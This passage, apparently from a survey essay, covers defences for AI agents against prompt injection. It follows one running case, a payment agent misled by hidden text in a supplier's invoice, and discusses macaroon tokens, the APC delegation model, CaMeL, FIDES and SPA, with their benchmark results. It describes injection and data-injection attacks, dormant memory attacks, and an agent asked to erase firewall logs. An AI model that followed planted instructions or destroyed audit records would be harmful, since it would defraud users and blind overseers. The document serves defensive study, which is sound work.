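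These conditions compare a new token only with its parent. If the main agent allowed three sub-agents to make ten payments each, all three tokens would meet the conditions, so the gateway would also have to count their payments together. Apart from the number of handovers, the conditions also let an agent pass on its authority in full.

### How macaroons prevent widening

*AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that an agent can't narrow its own OAuth token before passing it on, because only the authorisation server can do that. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, designed for cloud services, that its holder can narrow without the authorisation server. This token, called a macaroon, allows its holder to make a request as long as certain conditions, or caveats, are true.

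The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work back from the value to the key. Suppose the bank creates a macaroon for the company's account and keeps the root key K to itself. The chain of signatures might be

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount at most 5,000 euros")

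s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 18:00")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount exactly 4,800 euros").

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in plain text and only the latest signature. Alice's company adds the first two caveats and gives the main agent the version with s₂. The main agent adds the third and passes on the version with s₃. The sub-agent can add a fourth caveat by using s₃ as the key. It can't remove the third, because that would require s₂, which it never received and can't compute from s₃. The bank starts from K, recalculates the chain and checks that every caveat is true of the request. If the sub-agent added "amount at most 50,000 euros", the stricter caveats would still apply.

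A caveat can also require confirmation from someone else. Alice's company could add a caveat requiring its supplier register to confirm the payee's account. The agent would have to fetch this confirmation, which is itself a macaroon and may be valid for only a few seconds, and present it to the bank with the original macaroon. The bank could verify the confirmation without dealing directly with the register.

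Macaroons have drawbacks as evidence. Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because the key used to verify it can also forge one. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant that avoids this, and *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a related token, Biscuit, which other services can check offline. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it, and its caveats don't have to record who added them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds on macaroons but keeps the chain of delegations explicit, so a policy can depend on who delegated to whom.

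*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adapts macaroons to agents. Each agent adds its own name, the next recipient and the permissions it is passing on to the macaroon, and the final scope is the intersection of all these permissions. If an agent omits a permission by mistake, the result is a refusal rather than excess authority.

None of this helps with the handover in Alice's case, because the agent that read the email is the main agent. It could add a caveat restricting the payment to the attacker's account, which would be a valid narrowing. Attenuation protects Alice from a sub-agent that exceeds its instructions, but not from a main agent that gives the wrong instructions within its own scope.

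### The Agentic Principal Chain

An agent can also do harm by combining permissions. If it may read confidential documents and may send external email, it can leak the documents without breaking either rule. Muruaga's model from August 2026, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), therefore has the gateway keep a record of the whole session, not just of the current request. It contains:

- the scope of each agent, which covers resources, types of action and classes of data, along with combinations of actions that the policy forbids;
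- the chain of principals, starting with the human, and a budget with ceilings on matters such as the length of the chain, irreversible effects and total damage;
- the types of action that agents have already taken in the session;
- the purpose of the task, which the person or organisation starting the session declares in advance and the model cannot edit.

At each handover, the gateway compares the delegating agent's scope with the scope for the recipient's role. It keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes allow, and forbids every combination that either forbids. An action is then blocked unless it passes all six checks, which cover the agent's identity, its scope and budget, the link to this task, any required approval, whether a store for evidence is available, and the declared purpose.

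Muruaga assumes a strong adversary who, throughout a session, can plant text in what the agents read, take complete control of one agent or tool server, and observe which requests succeed. But the adversary can't compromise the gateway or the evidence store, forge signatures, or operate across sessions. This threat model moves trust from the language model to the gateway and evidence store, which an engineer can at least inspect.

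The main theorem about delegation concerns the damage within an agent's reach. The company gives each resource r a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. For an agent pᵢ, let R(pᵢ) be the resources in its scope, B(pᵢ) its damage ceiling and U(pᵢ) the amount of that budget already used. The agent can reach

D(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ B(pᵢ) − U(pᵢ)}.

The theorem is that D(pᵢ) ⊆ D(pᵢ₋₁) at every handover. This holds because the recipient's resources are a subset of the delegating agent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits the amount already used. Its remaining budget therefore can't be larger, and neither can the set of resources it can use within that budget.

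Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer record. Suppose the main agent has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.3. It has 0.5 left, so it can reach the calendar entry or the document but not the customer record. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each handover, so a sub-agent's ceiling would be 0.56. Subtracting the 0.3 already used leaves 0.26, enough only for the calendar entry.

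Without that default reduction, the theorem would still hold if the reachable damage stayed the same at every handover. It also measures which resources an agent can reach, not how badly the agent can misuse them. A manipulated sub-agent can do only the damage its position in the chain allows, but that may still include paying the wrong account.

### What the tests simulated

Muruaga, who designed the model, tested its reference implementation on 99 scripted scenarios, 23 positive and 76 negative. They covered chains of two to eight handovers and 20 categories of attack, such as attempts to widen a scope or spread a forbidden combination across several agents. The software gave the expected result in every scenario. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but the tests don't measure how often real agents would get into such situations.

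In a separate experiment, Muruaga used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language models carry out tasks with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, rather than relying on an injection to fool the model. It did this for 609 combinations of a user task and an attack. This is a sensible way to test a gateway, because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injections. In the banking tasks, attempts to send the attacker money succeeded 75% of the time without APC and never with it. The success rate of attempts to alter scheduled payments fell from 87.5% to 12.5%.

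The accounts were simulated, and so was the human approval in the tests that included it. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks without an outside team, and the main experiment didn't cover attackers who mix malicious and legitimate calls over many turns. As expected, one adaptive attack that split its steps between two sessions succeeded, because APC keeps no record from one session to the next.

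APC blocked the money transfers by forbidding combinations of actions, but Alice's agent has to combine reading an email with making a payment to do its job. Her declared purpose would therefore have to permit that combination. Muruaga leaves checks on the details of individual calls, such as the payee's account number, to other software. APC would probably let the false payment through unless the company treated every payee account as a separate resource.

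The protection also depends on someone listing the dangerous combinations correctly. On InjecAgent, another set of test attacks, APC stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

### A document that orders a code push

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) separates the agent that reads untrusted material from the agent that can act on it. Its framework stores permissions as relationships in a graph, such as a developer being allowed to view a folder or having delegated work to an agent. An agent can access a resource only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation the resource belongs to, and a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who has access to that resource.

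In one example, a developer delegates a project to a planning agent. The planner gives one agent permission to read a design document and can separately give a coding agent permission to write to the code repository. The document contains an attacker's instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may try to follow it, but the gateway refuses the attempt because that agent has no write permission.

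A push can still happen if the reading agent's report leads the planner to order one and the coding agent has a valid grant for it. The extra step improves security because the planner may ignore the attack, but it gives less protection when the task itself requires code changes based on the document. Alice's payment is divided in the same way, because her main agent reads the invoice and her sub-agent, which never sees it, has permission to pay.

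Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system lets an agent use a resource, there is a person with the same permission, a valid delegation chain from that person to the agent, and an active session in the right scope. An investigator could use this to establish whose authority covered an access. The system checks the current graph on every request, so if the developer removes a delegation, agents that depend on it lose access immediately. The proof assumes that the company has set up the graph correctly, and the protection requires every access to go through the gateway. In experiments on synthetic data, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 relationships, but Ibrahim and Li did not test attacks.

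### Two limits on Alice's payment

Alice's limit of 5,000 euros per invoice lets the false payment of 4,800 euros through. It caps the loss on each payment but not the total for the afternoon. An agent that paid the attacker ten times would stay within the limit each time and lose 48,000 euros. A ceiling on the number of payments or on the daily total would prevent that, though the first payment would still be lost.

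Limiting payments to accounts already on file stops the first payment. The gateway looks up the attacker's account number, doesn't find it and refuses the payment. It doesn't need to detect the hidden line or any manipulation of the model. A Progent-style rule on the account argument or a macaroon caveat that refers to the supplier register could enforce this limit.

The narrower limit also settles any dispute over whether Alice authorised this payment, because a grant that lists the suppliers' accounts doesn't cover it. If the gateway logs the refusal, the company learns that something has gone wrong and which agent's inputs to examine.

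The attacker would next target the list of suppliers. An email announcing new bank details could lead the agent to update a supplier's record and then pay the new account, so the agent must not have permission to edit the list. If a genuine supplier changed banks, its invoices would have to wait until a person updated the record. An attacker could still trick the agent into paying a real supplier twice, or could be a supplier with an account on the list, but in both cases the company would know who had the money.

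### Abuse within the limits and the price of narrower ones

A limit on actions allows a permitted act whether Alice wanted it or an attacker requested it. Muruaga reports that, in the InjecAgent cases where a single permitted action was enough to cause harm, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded with the full policy in place. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the policy, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. Reece (2026) also acknowledges, in the individual Internet-Draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, that limits on delegated authority don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it legitimately holds.

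Many tasks are also too open-ended to define in advance. Alice can list her suppliers' accounts, but if she asks an agent to sort out a dispute with a supplier, nobody can predict which files and messages it will need. Veski and colleagues call it "inherently intractable" to derive a perfectly minimal set of permissions from arbitrary requests.

Supporters of limits reply that the company should replace broad, standing permissions with narrow ones that are granted for each task and expire when it ends. Veski and colleagues automate this with a small text-matching model. Before any agent starts work, the model compares the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects the closest matches, up to a fixed number. On systems with more than 3,100 functions, it found every permission the task needed in about 91% of cases. In the rest, the agent would lack something it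 needed. The model also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with the user's full access, which greatly reduces what an attacker could exploit. The evaluation measured whether the model selected the right functions, but not whether it chose the right payee.

Progent updates its rules as a task develops, which suits open-ended tasks better. An LLM drafts the updates, so planted text might influence them. According to Muruaga, the current version uses a logic-checking program to determine whether each update narrows or widens the agent's authority. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow it and requires explicit approval for any that widen it.

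Stricter limits make agents less useful. In Muruaga's tests of 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. Completion fell further on the banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approval and to 58.8% with it. Even with approval, the agent failed at about one in seven of the banking tasks it would otherwise have completed. Progent reached 59.7% on the banking tasks in a comparison with hand-written rules, so the loss doesn't seem unique to APC.

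Limits on Alice's agent seem worthwhile for payments, because her suppliers' accounts are easy to list and a delayed invoice usually does less harm than a stolen payment. Such limits help less when an agent handles open-ended correspondence, because its work often requires the same actions an attacker would want it to take.

### Authority that crosses organisations

These designs work best when one organisation controls the agents, the permissions and the gateway. Veski and colleagues assume a single network, and Ibrahim and Li assume a central trust domain. But Alice's company might hire an outside payment service whose sub-agent contacts the bank. The bank would then receive a chain of grants that began at a company it may never have dealt with, and it would need to know whether each grant stayed within the scope of the one before it.

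Reece's draft of August 2026 sets out ten requirements for this situation but doesn't propose a mechanism. The bank should be able to verify from the grant itself that no handover widened the scope and that no intermediary replaced Alice's name. The agent presenting the grant should have to prove that it holds the matching key, so a thief couldn't use a copy. The bank should also be able to decide without contacting Alice's company for every payment. Such calls would cause delays, make the bank depend on the company's servers, and reveal to the company when and where its agent used its authority.

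The bank should allow the request only if the agent is authorised to take this type of action and Alice is entitled to use this particular account. If the bank checked only the agent's authority, an attacker could direct a properly authorised agent at someone else's account, making the agent a confused deputy again. Giving the agent all of Alice's permissions would avoid that mistake, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then have her full authority.

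Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets these needs. OAuth Token Exchange, for example, does not let an arbitrary recipient verify that the scope narrowed at every step. *AIP* adds that OAuth cannot verify tokens across organisations unless they have already set up a trust relationship.

Some difficulty will remain with any mechanism. Offline checks can miss a recent cancellation, so Reece would have the bank refuse payments when its cancellation data is older than a set limit. First contact is harder, because someone has to establish that the signing key belongs to Alice's company. Once the bank has done this, it can rely on the result in later dealings, even when the company changes its keys.

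All these requirements also assume that the agent has no other route to the same account. If it can also use Alice's saved bank login, it might present a narrow, valid grant but make the payment through the login. The grant would then pass every check even though it didn't govern the payment. Reece therefore recommends that a verifier asked whether the delegation governed the action report "indeterminate" if it can't rule out such a route.

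## Tracking which inputs shaped an action

A request to pay 4,800 euros to a particular account looks the same whether the account number came from the company's supplier register or from an attacker's email, and Alice's token doesn't record where the number came from. If Alice can list the payees in advance, restricting payments to that list solves the problem, but many tasks don't allow that. Some security researchers argue that a chain of grants is incomplete unless the system also records, while the agent works, whose data determined each action. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues want software to check the provenance graph as well as the delegation graph before each tool call.

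Some attacks don't need an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send money to an attacker if the attacker chose one of the values. In Alice's case, the attacker could have left out the hidden line and changed the visible account number on the invoice instead. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none, and a careful human clerk might pay the invoice too. But a system that has recorded where the number came from can stop the payment or at least refer it to someone.

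The system has to make this record before the payment to be able to stop it. Reconstructing the sources afterwards is also harder, because a model's output doesn't show which passages in the context window influenced it.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

The main technique for tracking which inputs shaped an action is information flow control, which goes back to a mathematical model Dorothy Denning published in 1976. It attaches labels to data, carries them over as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them before any consequential action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to LLM agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

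In the simplest version, every piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which marks it as public or secret. Alice's instruction might be trusted and public, a supplier's email untrusted and public, and the company's payroll trusted and secret. An integrity label is a basic kind of provenance label, a tag that records where data came from and whether that source is trusted.

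When a program combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. A payment request built from Alice's instruction and the supplier's email is therefore untrusted. A report that draws on the payroll and the email is both untrusted and secret.

The labels can also be sets of people. A confidentiality label then lists who may read the data and an integrity label lists who may have written it. If z is derived from x and y,

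readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a price list, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The payment request in Alice's case would have the writers {Alice, supplier}. This list is much more useful to an investigator than the label "untrusted", but it includes everyone who could have influenced the request, even those who may have had no effect on it. It would also contain the supplier rather than the attacker who tampered with the supplier's email.

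Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it is labelled trusted. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. This second policy, for confidentiality, limits what a manipulated agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself.

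LLMs make the labelling difficult. In a conventional program, an engineer can follow a value from one variable to the next. A model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably say which passages produced a given output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output gets the combined label of everything in the context. After Alice's agent opens one outside email, every later request it makes is labelled untrusted, even a payment to an account that Alice typed in herself. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. The agent completed 98.8% of them without a policy and 37.5% when software enforced these combined labels.

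### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. Suppose Alice asks for a particular supplier's latest invoice to be paid. The privileged model, which writes the plan, receives her request but never the contents of the email. It might produce a short program such as this invented one:

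```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to a second, quarantined model, which returns the amount and the account number. This model has no tools. The hidden line may cause it to return the attacker's account number, but the model can't add a step to the program or send an email.

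The interpreter also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but unlike the capability tokens in AgentCap, they label data and do not grant permission. The account number's record shows that it came from the supplier's email. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it checks the policy for payments. If the policy requires the account number to come from a trusted source, the interpreter doesn't make the payment.

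The fixed program stops the hidden text from adding a new action, such as forwarding Alice's mailbox. But the program Alice wanted would still accept the attacker's account number if nobody had written a policy for the "account" field. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's security guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

The tracking can also miss cases where an input affects an action without being copied into it. In an explicit flow, a value moves from the email into the payment, while in an implicit flow, the email affects whether a step happens, as when the program pays only if the invoice is marked overdue. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks implicit flows. In an independent test of attacks that plant false data, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode and none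 against the strict mode. The same test confirmed that complete, precise policies are hard to define outside a benchmark.

CaMeL's fixed plan also rules out some useful tasks. Alice could not ask it to do whatever her manager requests in a message, because the privileged model would have to write the program without access to that message.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time. Whenever a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with that of the model's context. It leaves trusted fields visible and stores untrusted ones in variables. Only the variables' names enter the model's context, so the context remains trusted.

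The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in a new variable. It can also read the variable itself, so FIDES allows plans that depend on what the agent reads, which CaMeL does not. However, reading the variable makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most consequential actions.

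A middle way is to restrict the form of the answer. If the model only needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. An attacker might still control that answer, but would struggle to fit an instruction into a single bit. A company could reasonably create a calendar entry based on such an answer. Costa and colleagues designed this feature but left it out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

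Microsoft (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Setting | No policy checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES with policy checks |
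|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Under attack, the agent without policy checks carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded they weren't real.

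Two features of the test make their zero less impressive. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so they knew where the attacks would come from when they placed the labels, whereas a company would have to guess. The policies in the test also didn't check the arguments of tool calls, so a plan could have passed even if it copied an account number from an email into a payment without the planning model seeing the number. Costa and colleagues mention that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments, and Alice's company would need one.

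*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a task success rate of 77% for CaMeL. This is well above the FIDES figures with GPT-4o, but the underlying models and policies differ, so it doesn't show that CaMeL is the better design. FIDES did much better with a stronger model, completing 68% of tasks in the travel setting with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, improved on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With GPT-5, their system, Prudentia, completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without involving a person, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. When a person could approve any number of blocked steps, Prudentia completed 80.0%, while a basic agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 72.3%. Prudentia needed about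 7 interventions across all the tasks it completed, and the basic agent needed 52. No attacks succeeded, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would always spot and reject a malicious request. With GPT-4o, the extra planning raised the cost of a banking task to about 3.9 cents, roughly ten times as much as with a simple labelled agent.

Girrens and Wang's SPA, from August 2026, is stricter. A model writes a complete plan in a small purpose-built language, and a program checks every explicit and implicit flow before the first tool runs. With GPT-5.4-nano, no attack succeeded in 949 runs. But task success without attacks fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they turned the label checks on, because the checks rejected about half of all plans. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped all but four of the attacks, so on these figures the labels add little protection for a large drop in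 task success. They add so little partly because the benchmark's attacks mostly try to make the agent carry out new instructions, which a fixed plan resists well. The benchmark is a weak test of the attack that labels are best at stopping, in which the plan is right and one value is wrong.

Two other results from September 2026 are more encouraging about how much defences reduce task completion. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports 61% task success and no successful attacks on AgentDyn, another benchmark, using the open model Qwen3 235B. CaMeL also let few attacks through in that comparison but completed far fewer tasks. Part of the improvement came from telling the agent which rule it had broken so that it could try another approach, whereas a refusal without that explanation didn't help. The other result, on messages between agents, is discussed below.

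Rules about tool calls remain a serious alternative to labels. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, such rules cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in Progent's revised evaluation, while success on harmless tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. A company that can write good rules for its payments will probably see fewer harmless tasks fail than it would with strict labels. Labels are worth those extra failures mainly when the right action and the wrong one differ only in where a value came from.

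### Where Alice's account number came from

Suppose Alice's company uses labels with a stricter policy than the one in the FIDES tests. The system labels the email as untrusted text from outside the company. A quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number, and both inherit the email's label. The payment tool requires a trusted account number, so the software blocks the payment or asks Alice about it.

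The policy can't also require the amount to come from a trusted source. Invoice amounts nearly always come from the supplier, so that rule would block almost every payment. It makes more sense to set a separate requirement for each argument, as Girrens and Wang suggest for future systems, and to rely on Alice's 5,000-euro ceiling to limit the loss from a false amount.

Unlike the bank's single line, the log could now record which email the account number came from, when the agent read that email and which model extracted the number. This record is direct evidence for the finding on cause, but it requires labels that identify the source, as CaMeL's do. A plain "untrusted" label would be enough to block the payment but wouldn't show which of the afternoon's forty emails the number came from.

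A better plan would take only the amount from the email and look up the account in the supplier register. Even this can fail under strict tracking. Alice told her agent to pay "our suppliers", so the agent learns from the email which supplier to look up. In SPA, the result of a lookup inherits the label of whatever went into it, so the genuine account number from the company's own register would be labelled untrusted. The strict rule protects against an attacker who controls the name and makes the agent pay the wrong supplier, but that attacker could only choose among real suppliers. A company could therefore decide to trust any account that comes from the register, for the same reason that FIDES accepts a choice from a short list.

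### A supplier that really has changed banks

Now suppose the supplier really has changed banks and emails its new account number. This email gets the same label as the attacker's because both came from the same outside address. A policy based only on the source must treat them alike, so it will either block a legitimate payment or allow a fraudulent one. Better models don't help, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

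Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which would catch a stranger posing as the supplier. This would not catch the attack in Alice's case, because the email really did come from the supplier and the attacker had altered its contents.

A person with other information has to decide. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish two ways of asking them. The person can approve a single action, such as this payment, or endorse the data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. In their example of an email containing ten tasks, asking for approval would interrupt the person ten times, while asking for endorsement would interrupt them once. Likewise, if the supplier has ten open invoices, endorsing the new account number once is more convenient than approving each payment.

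Endorsement can also be dangerous if it covers too much. In Prudentia, the model reads endorsed text without losing any of its powers. If Alice endorsed the whole email because the bank details looked plausible, she would also be endorsing the white text she couldn't see. Her company would do better to endorse only the account number, and only after someone had called the supplier on a phone number already on file. Girrens and Wang similarly recommend narrow endorsements that follow an explicit check. Once a colleague has entered the confirmed account number in the register, later payments can use it without another question.

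Defenders of labels can fairly reply that this case is only a weak objection. Many companies already have people confirm changes of bank details, and for good reason. Without labels, an agent would have to ask about every payment to be equally safe, or ask about none and be less safe. Labels limit the questions to payments where an outsider supplied something important, but they don't ensure that people answer those questions well.

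### When labels spread or disappear

Labels spread fastest through free text. If Alice asks for a reply to a supplier's complaint, the agent has to read the complaint, past correspondence and perhaps a few web pages, and everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted. If nearly every action has the same label, a policy or an investigator can't use it to tell them apart. In AgentDojo, for example, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the messaging tasks require the agent to choose its next steps from what it reads. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these, and it is hard to argue that it should allow them.

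Researchers have tried to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that searches for the part of the context that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from that part alone, so the new response can have a less restrictive label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists other systems, including Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments in a tool call. These methods are promising for tasks that mix many sources. But a system that estimates influence can be wrong, and then it loses the firm guarantee that made labels attractive.

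Free text also allows harm that a policy on actions won't catch. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model leave an important complaint out of a summary, and the agent would send the misleading summary to the right person by the right route. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't count attacks that only altered text as successful.

Memory creates the opposite problem, because labels can get lost there. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that reads an invoice on Monday, saves the details, and is asked on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved its notes as plain text, an attacker's account number from the invoice would now look like information the agent already had. SPA therefore stores each value together with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description, such as "account number from Monday's invoice", and when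 the program retrieves the value, the untrusted label comes back with it. In tests with the label checks on, later plans found and reused a stored value in 89.9% of the cases where one was available, so the labels evidently don't make memory useless. It is less clear how well they protect against attacks designed to lie dormant in memory, which Girrens and Wang acknowledge their tests barely covered.

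Both problems arise when one agent hands work to another. If Alice's main agent sends the account number on in a plain-text message, the payment sub-agent receives what looks like an order from the main agent, with no record that the number came from the email. If the message keeps its label, the sub-agent is working from untrusted instructions and may not be allowed to pay anyone.

One solution is to let a message inform the next agent without authorising it to do anything. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) tests a system that does this. In 2,240 AgentDojo runs under attack, the system completed the user's task securely 1,607 times, or about 72%, and the benchmark recorded no successful attack. The undefended agent in the same setup completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks securely, far fewer than undefended agents elsewhere, so the setup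 may have been unusual. Still, the result suggests that labels can be preserved when one agent hands work to another without stopping the work.

All of this assumes that one organisation runs the agents and the software that tracks the labels. CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are not malicious, so a malicious tool could return false data under a trusted label. The labels also stop at the edge of the company. The bank receives an account number, an amount and a valid token, but it can't tell that the account number came from an email unless Alice's company sends that information too and the bank has some reason to believe it.

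## Records kept outside the agent's control

Alice's company could send the bank a record showing that the account number came from an email, but the bank would have reason to be cautious, because the company wants its 4,800 euros back and runs the servers that hold the record. The agent's vendor has different interests and might produce different logs. IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, observes that an operator's own log is useful in daily work but is weak evidence against that operator if the operator is dishonest or can't be reached.

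The agent's own explanation is even less reliable. If someone asks why it paid this account, the model generates its answer from the same context window that contains the attacker's text, and the hidden line could have told it to describe the payment as routine. Even without such an instruction, the answer is newly generated and may not match what led the model to choose the account. A signature on the answer would prove which agent gave it, but not that it was true.

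An agent with enough access can also destroy the evidence. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad write access.

Supporters of independent records conclude that whoever can observe a step should record it. Alice's own software can record her instruction, the company's authorisation server can record the grant, and the bank can record the payment, all without relying on the agent's account. Anyone falsifying the whole story would have to change records at several organisations, which don't all benefit from the same lie.

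*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and wants a refund, but can't tell which of the three agents went wrong. Each company could produce a log in which its own agent did as it was told, so the fault can be found only by comparing what each agent received with what it passed on.

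This argument is strongest when several organisations are involved and one may later dispute what happened. *EP Architecture* accepts that ordinary logging is enough within a single trusted organisation that never has to prove anything to outsiders. If Alice's agent only sorted her own files, a system of independent witnesses would be a waste of money.

### Where the trail breaks between agents

The joint guidance's chapter on accountability risks gives an example in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. The planning, retrieval and execution agents each made a small decision, so investigators struggle to determine which component or design choice caused the error. The agents' reasoning is opaque and the logs are fragmented. Some tools also operate outside the organisation's monitoring, so it may have no record of what they did.

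More logging is of limited help. The agencies point out that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce huge logs with much repetition, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, including the tools each agent used and the information it retrieved. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, that a person review any request to delete audit records, and that several independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against system logs. These measures are sensible, and the ban on write access would have saved the firewall logs in the insider example. But the guidance doesn't specify how an investigator should connect entries from different systems.

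In Alice's case, the mail server recorded the email, the main agent recorded the handover, and the bank recorded the transfer. An investigator could match these records by time if the company's agents were making few payments, but if they were paying hundreds of invoices an hour, several emails and handovers would fit each transfer.

Attribution can be slow even when there is no known manipulation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government received no report of it until September. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was spent identifying the agent and how much was spent deciding to report it. If the portal had kept a record naming the agent and its operator, Australian officials could at least have started asking questions without waiting for the report.

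### Six events and two delegations

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue that matching records afterwards can fail even if every log is complete and accurate. They prove that ordinary logs don't generally contain enough information to determine which actions belong to which delegation. They work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software.

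In one example, one agent holds two delegations, d₁ and d₂, during overlapping periods. It uses a file store (Drive), a messaging service (Slack) and a shared wiki (Confluence). Each event carries a trace identifier, a code that monitoring software uses to link the steps set off by one request.

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a Drive file | A |
| e₂ | Read a Slack message | B |
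| e₃ | Read another Drive file | A |
| e₄ | Read a Confluence page | B |
| e₅ | Post to Slack | B |
| e₆ | Write a Drive file | A |

Mishra and Sharad give two rules for assigning the events and present the results as different assignments that fit the same logs, but in the example as printed the results are identical. The first rule puts everything in trace A under d₁, and the second puts everything done in Drive under d₁. Every event in trace A is a Drive event and no event in trace B is, so both rules put e₁, e₃ and e₆ under d₁ and the rest under d₂.

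Suppose the Slack post, e₅, also belongs to the first delegation, d₁. Then d₁ led the agent to read two files, write one and post on Slack, while the second delegation, d₂, only involved reading. The log entries would be the same if the post belonged to d₂, because none of them names a delegation. If the post leaked confidential figures, an investigator would need to know which delegation it came under, and couldn't tell from the log. Six events can be assigned to two delegations in 62 ways (2⁶ − 2) if each delegation covers at least one event, and the log is consistent with all of them.

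The proof generalises this. Let E be the events, C the causal links between them, A their recorded attributes (such as the time, tool and user), and R the true assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary monitoring works like a function that receives all four and outputs three:

F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A).

Now take at least two events and two delegations, and choose two different assignments, R and R′. Since F discards the assignment,

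F(E, C, A, R) = F(E, C, A, R′).

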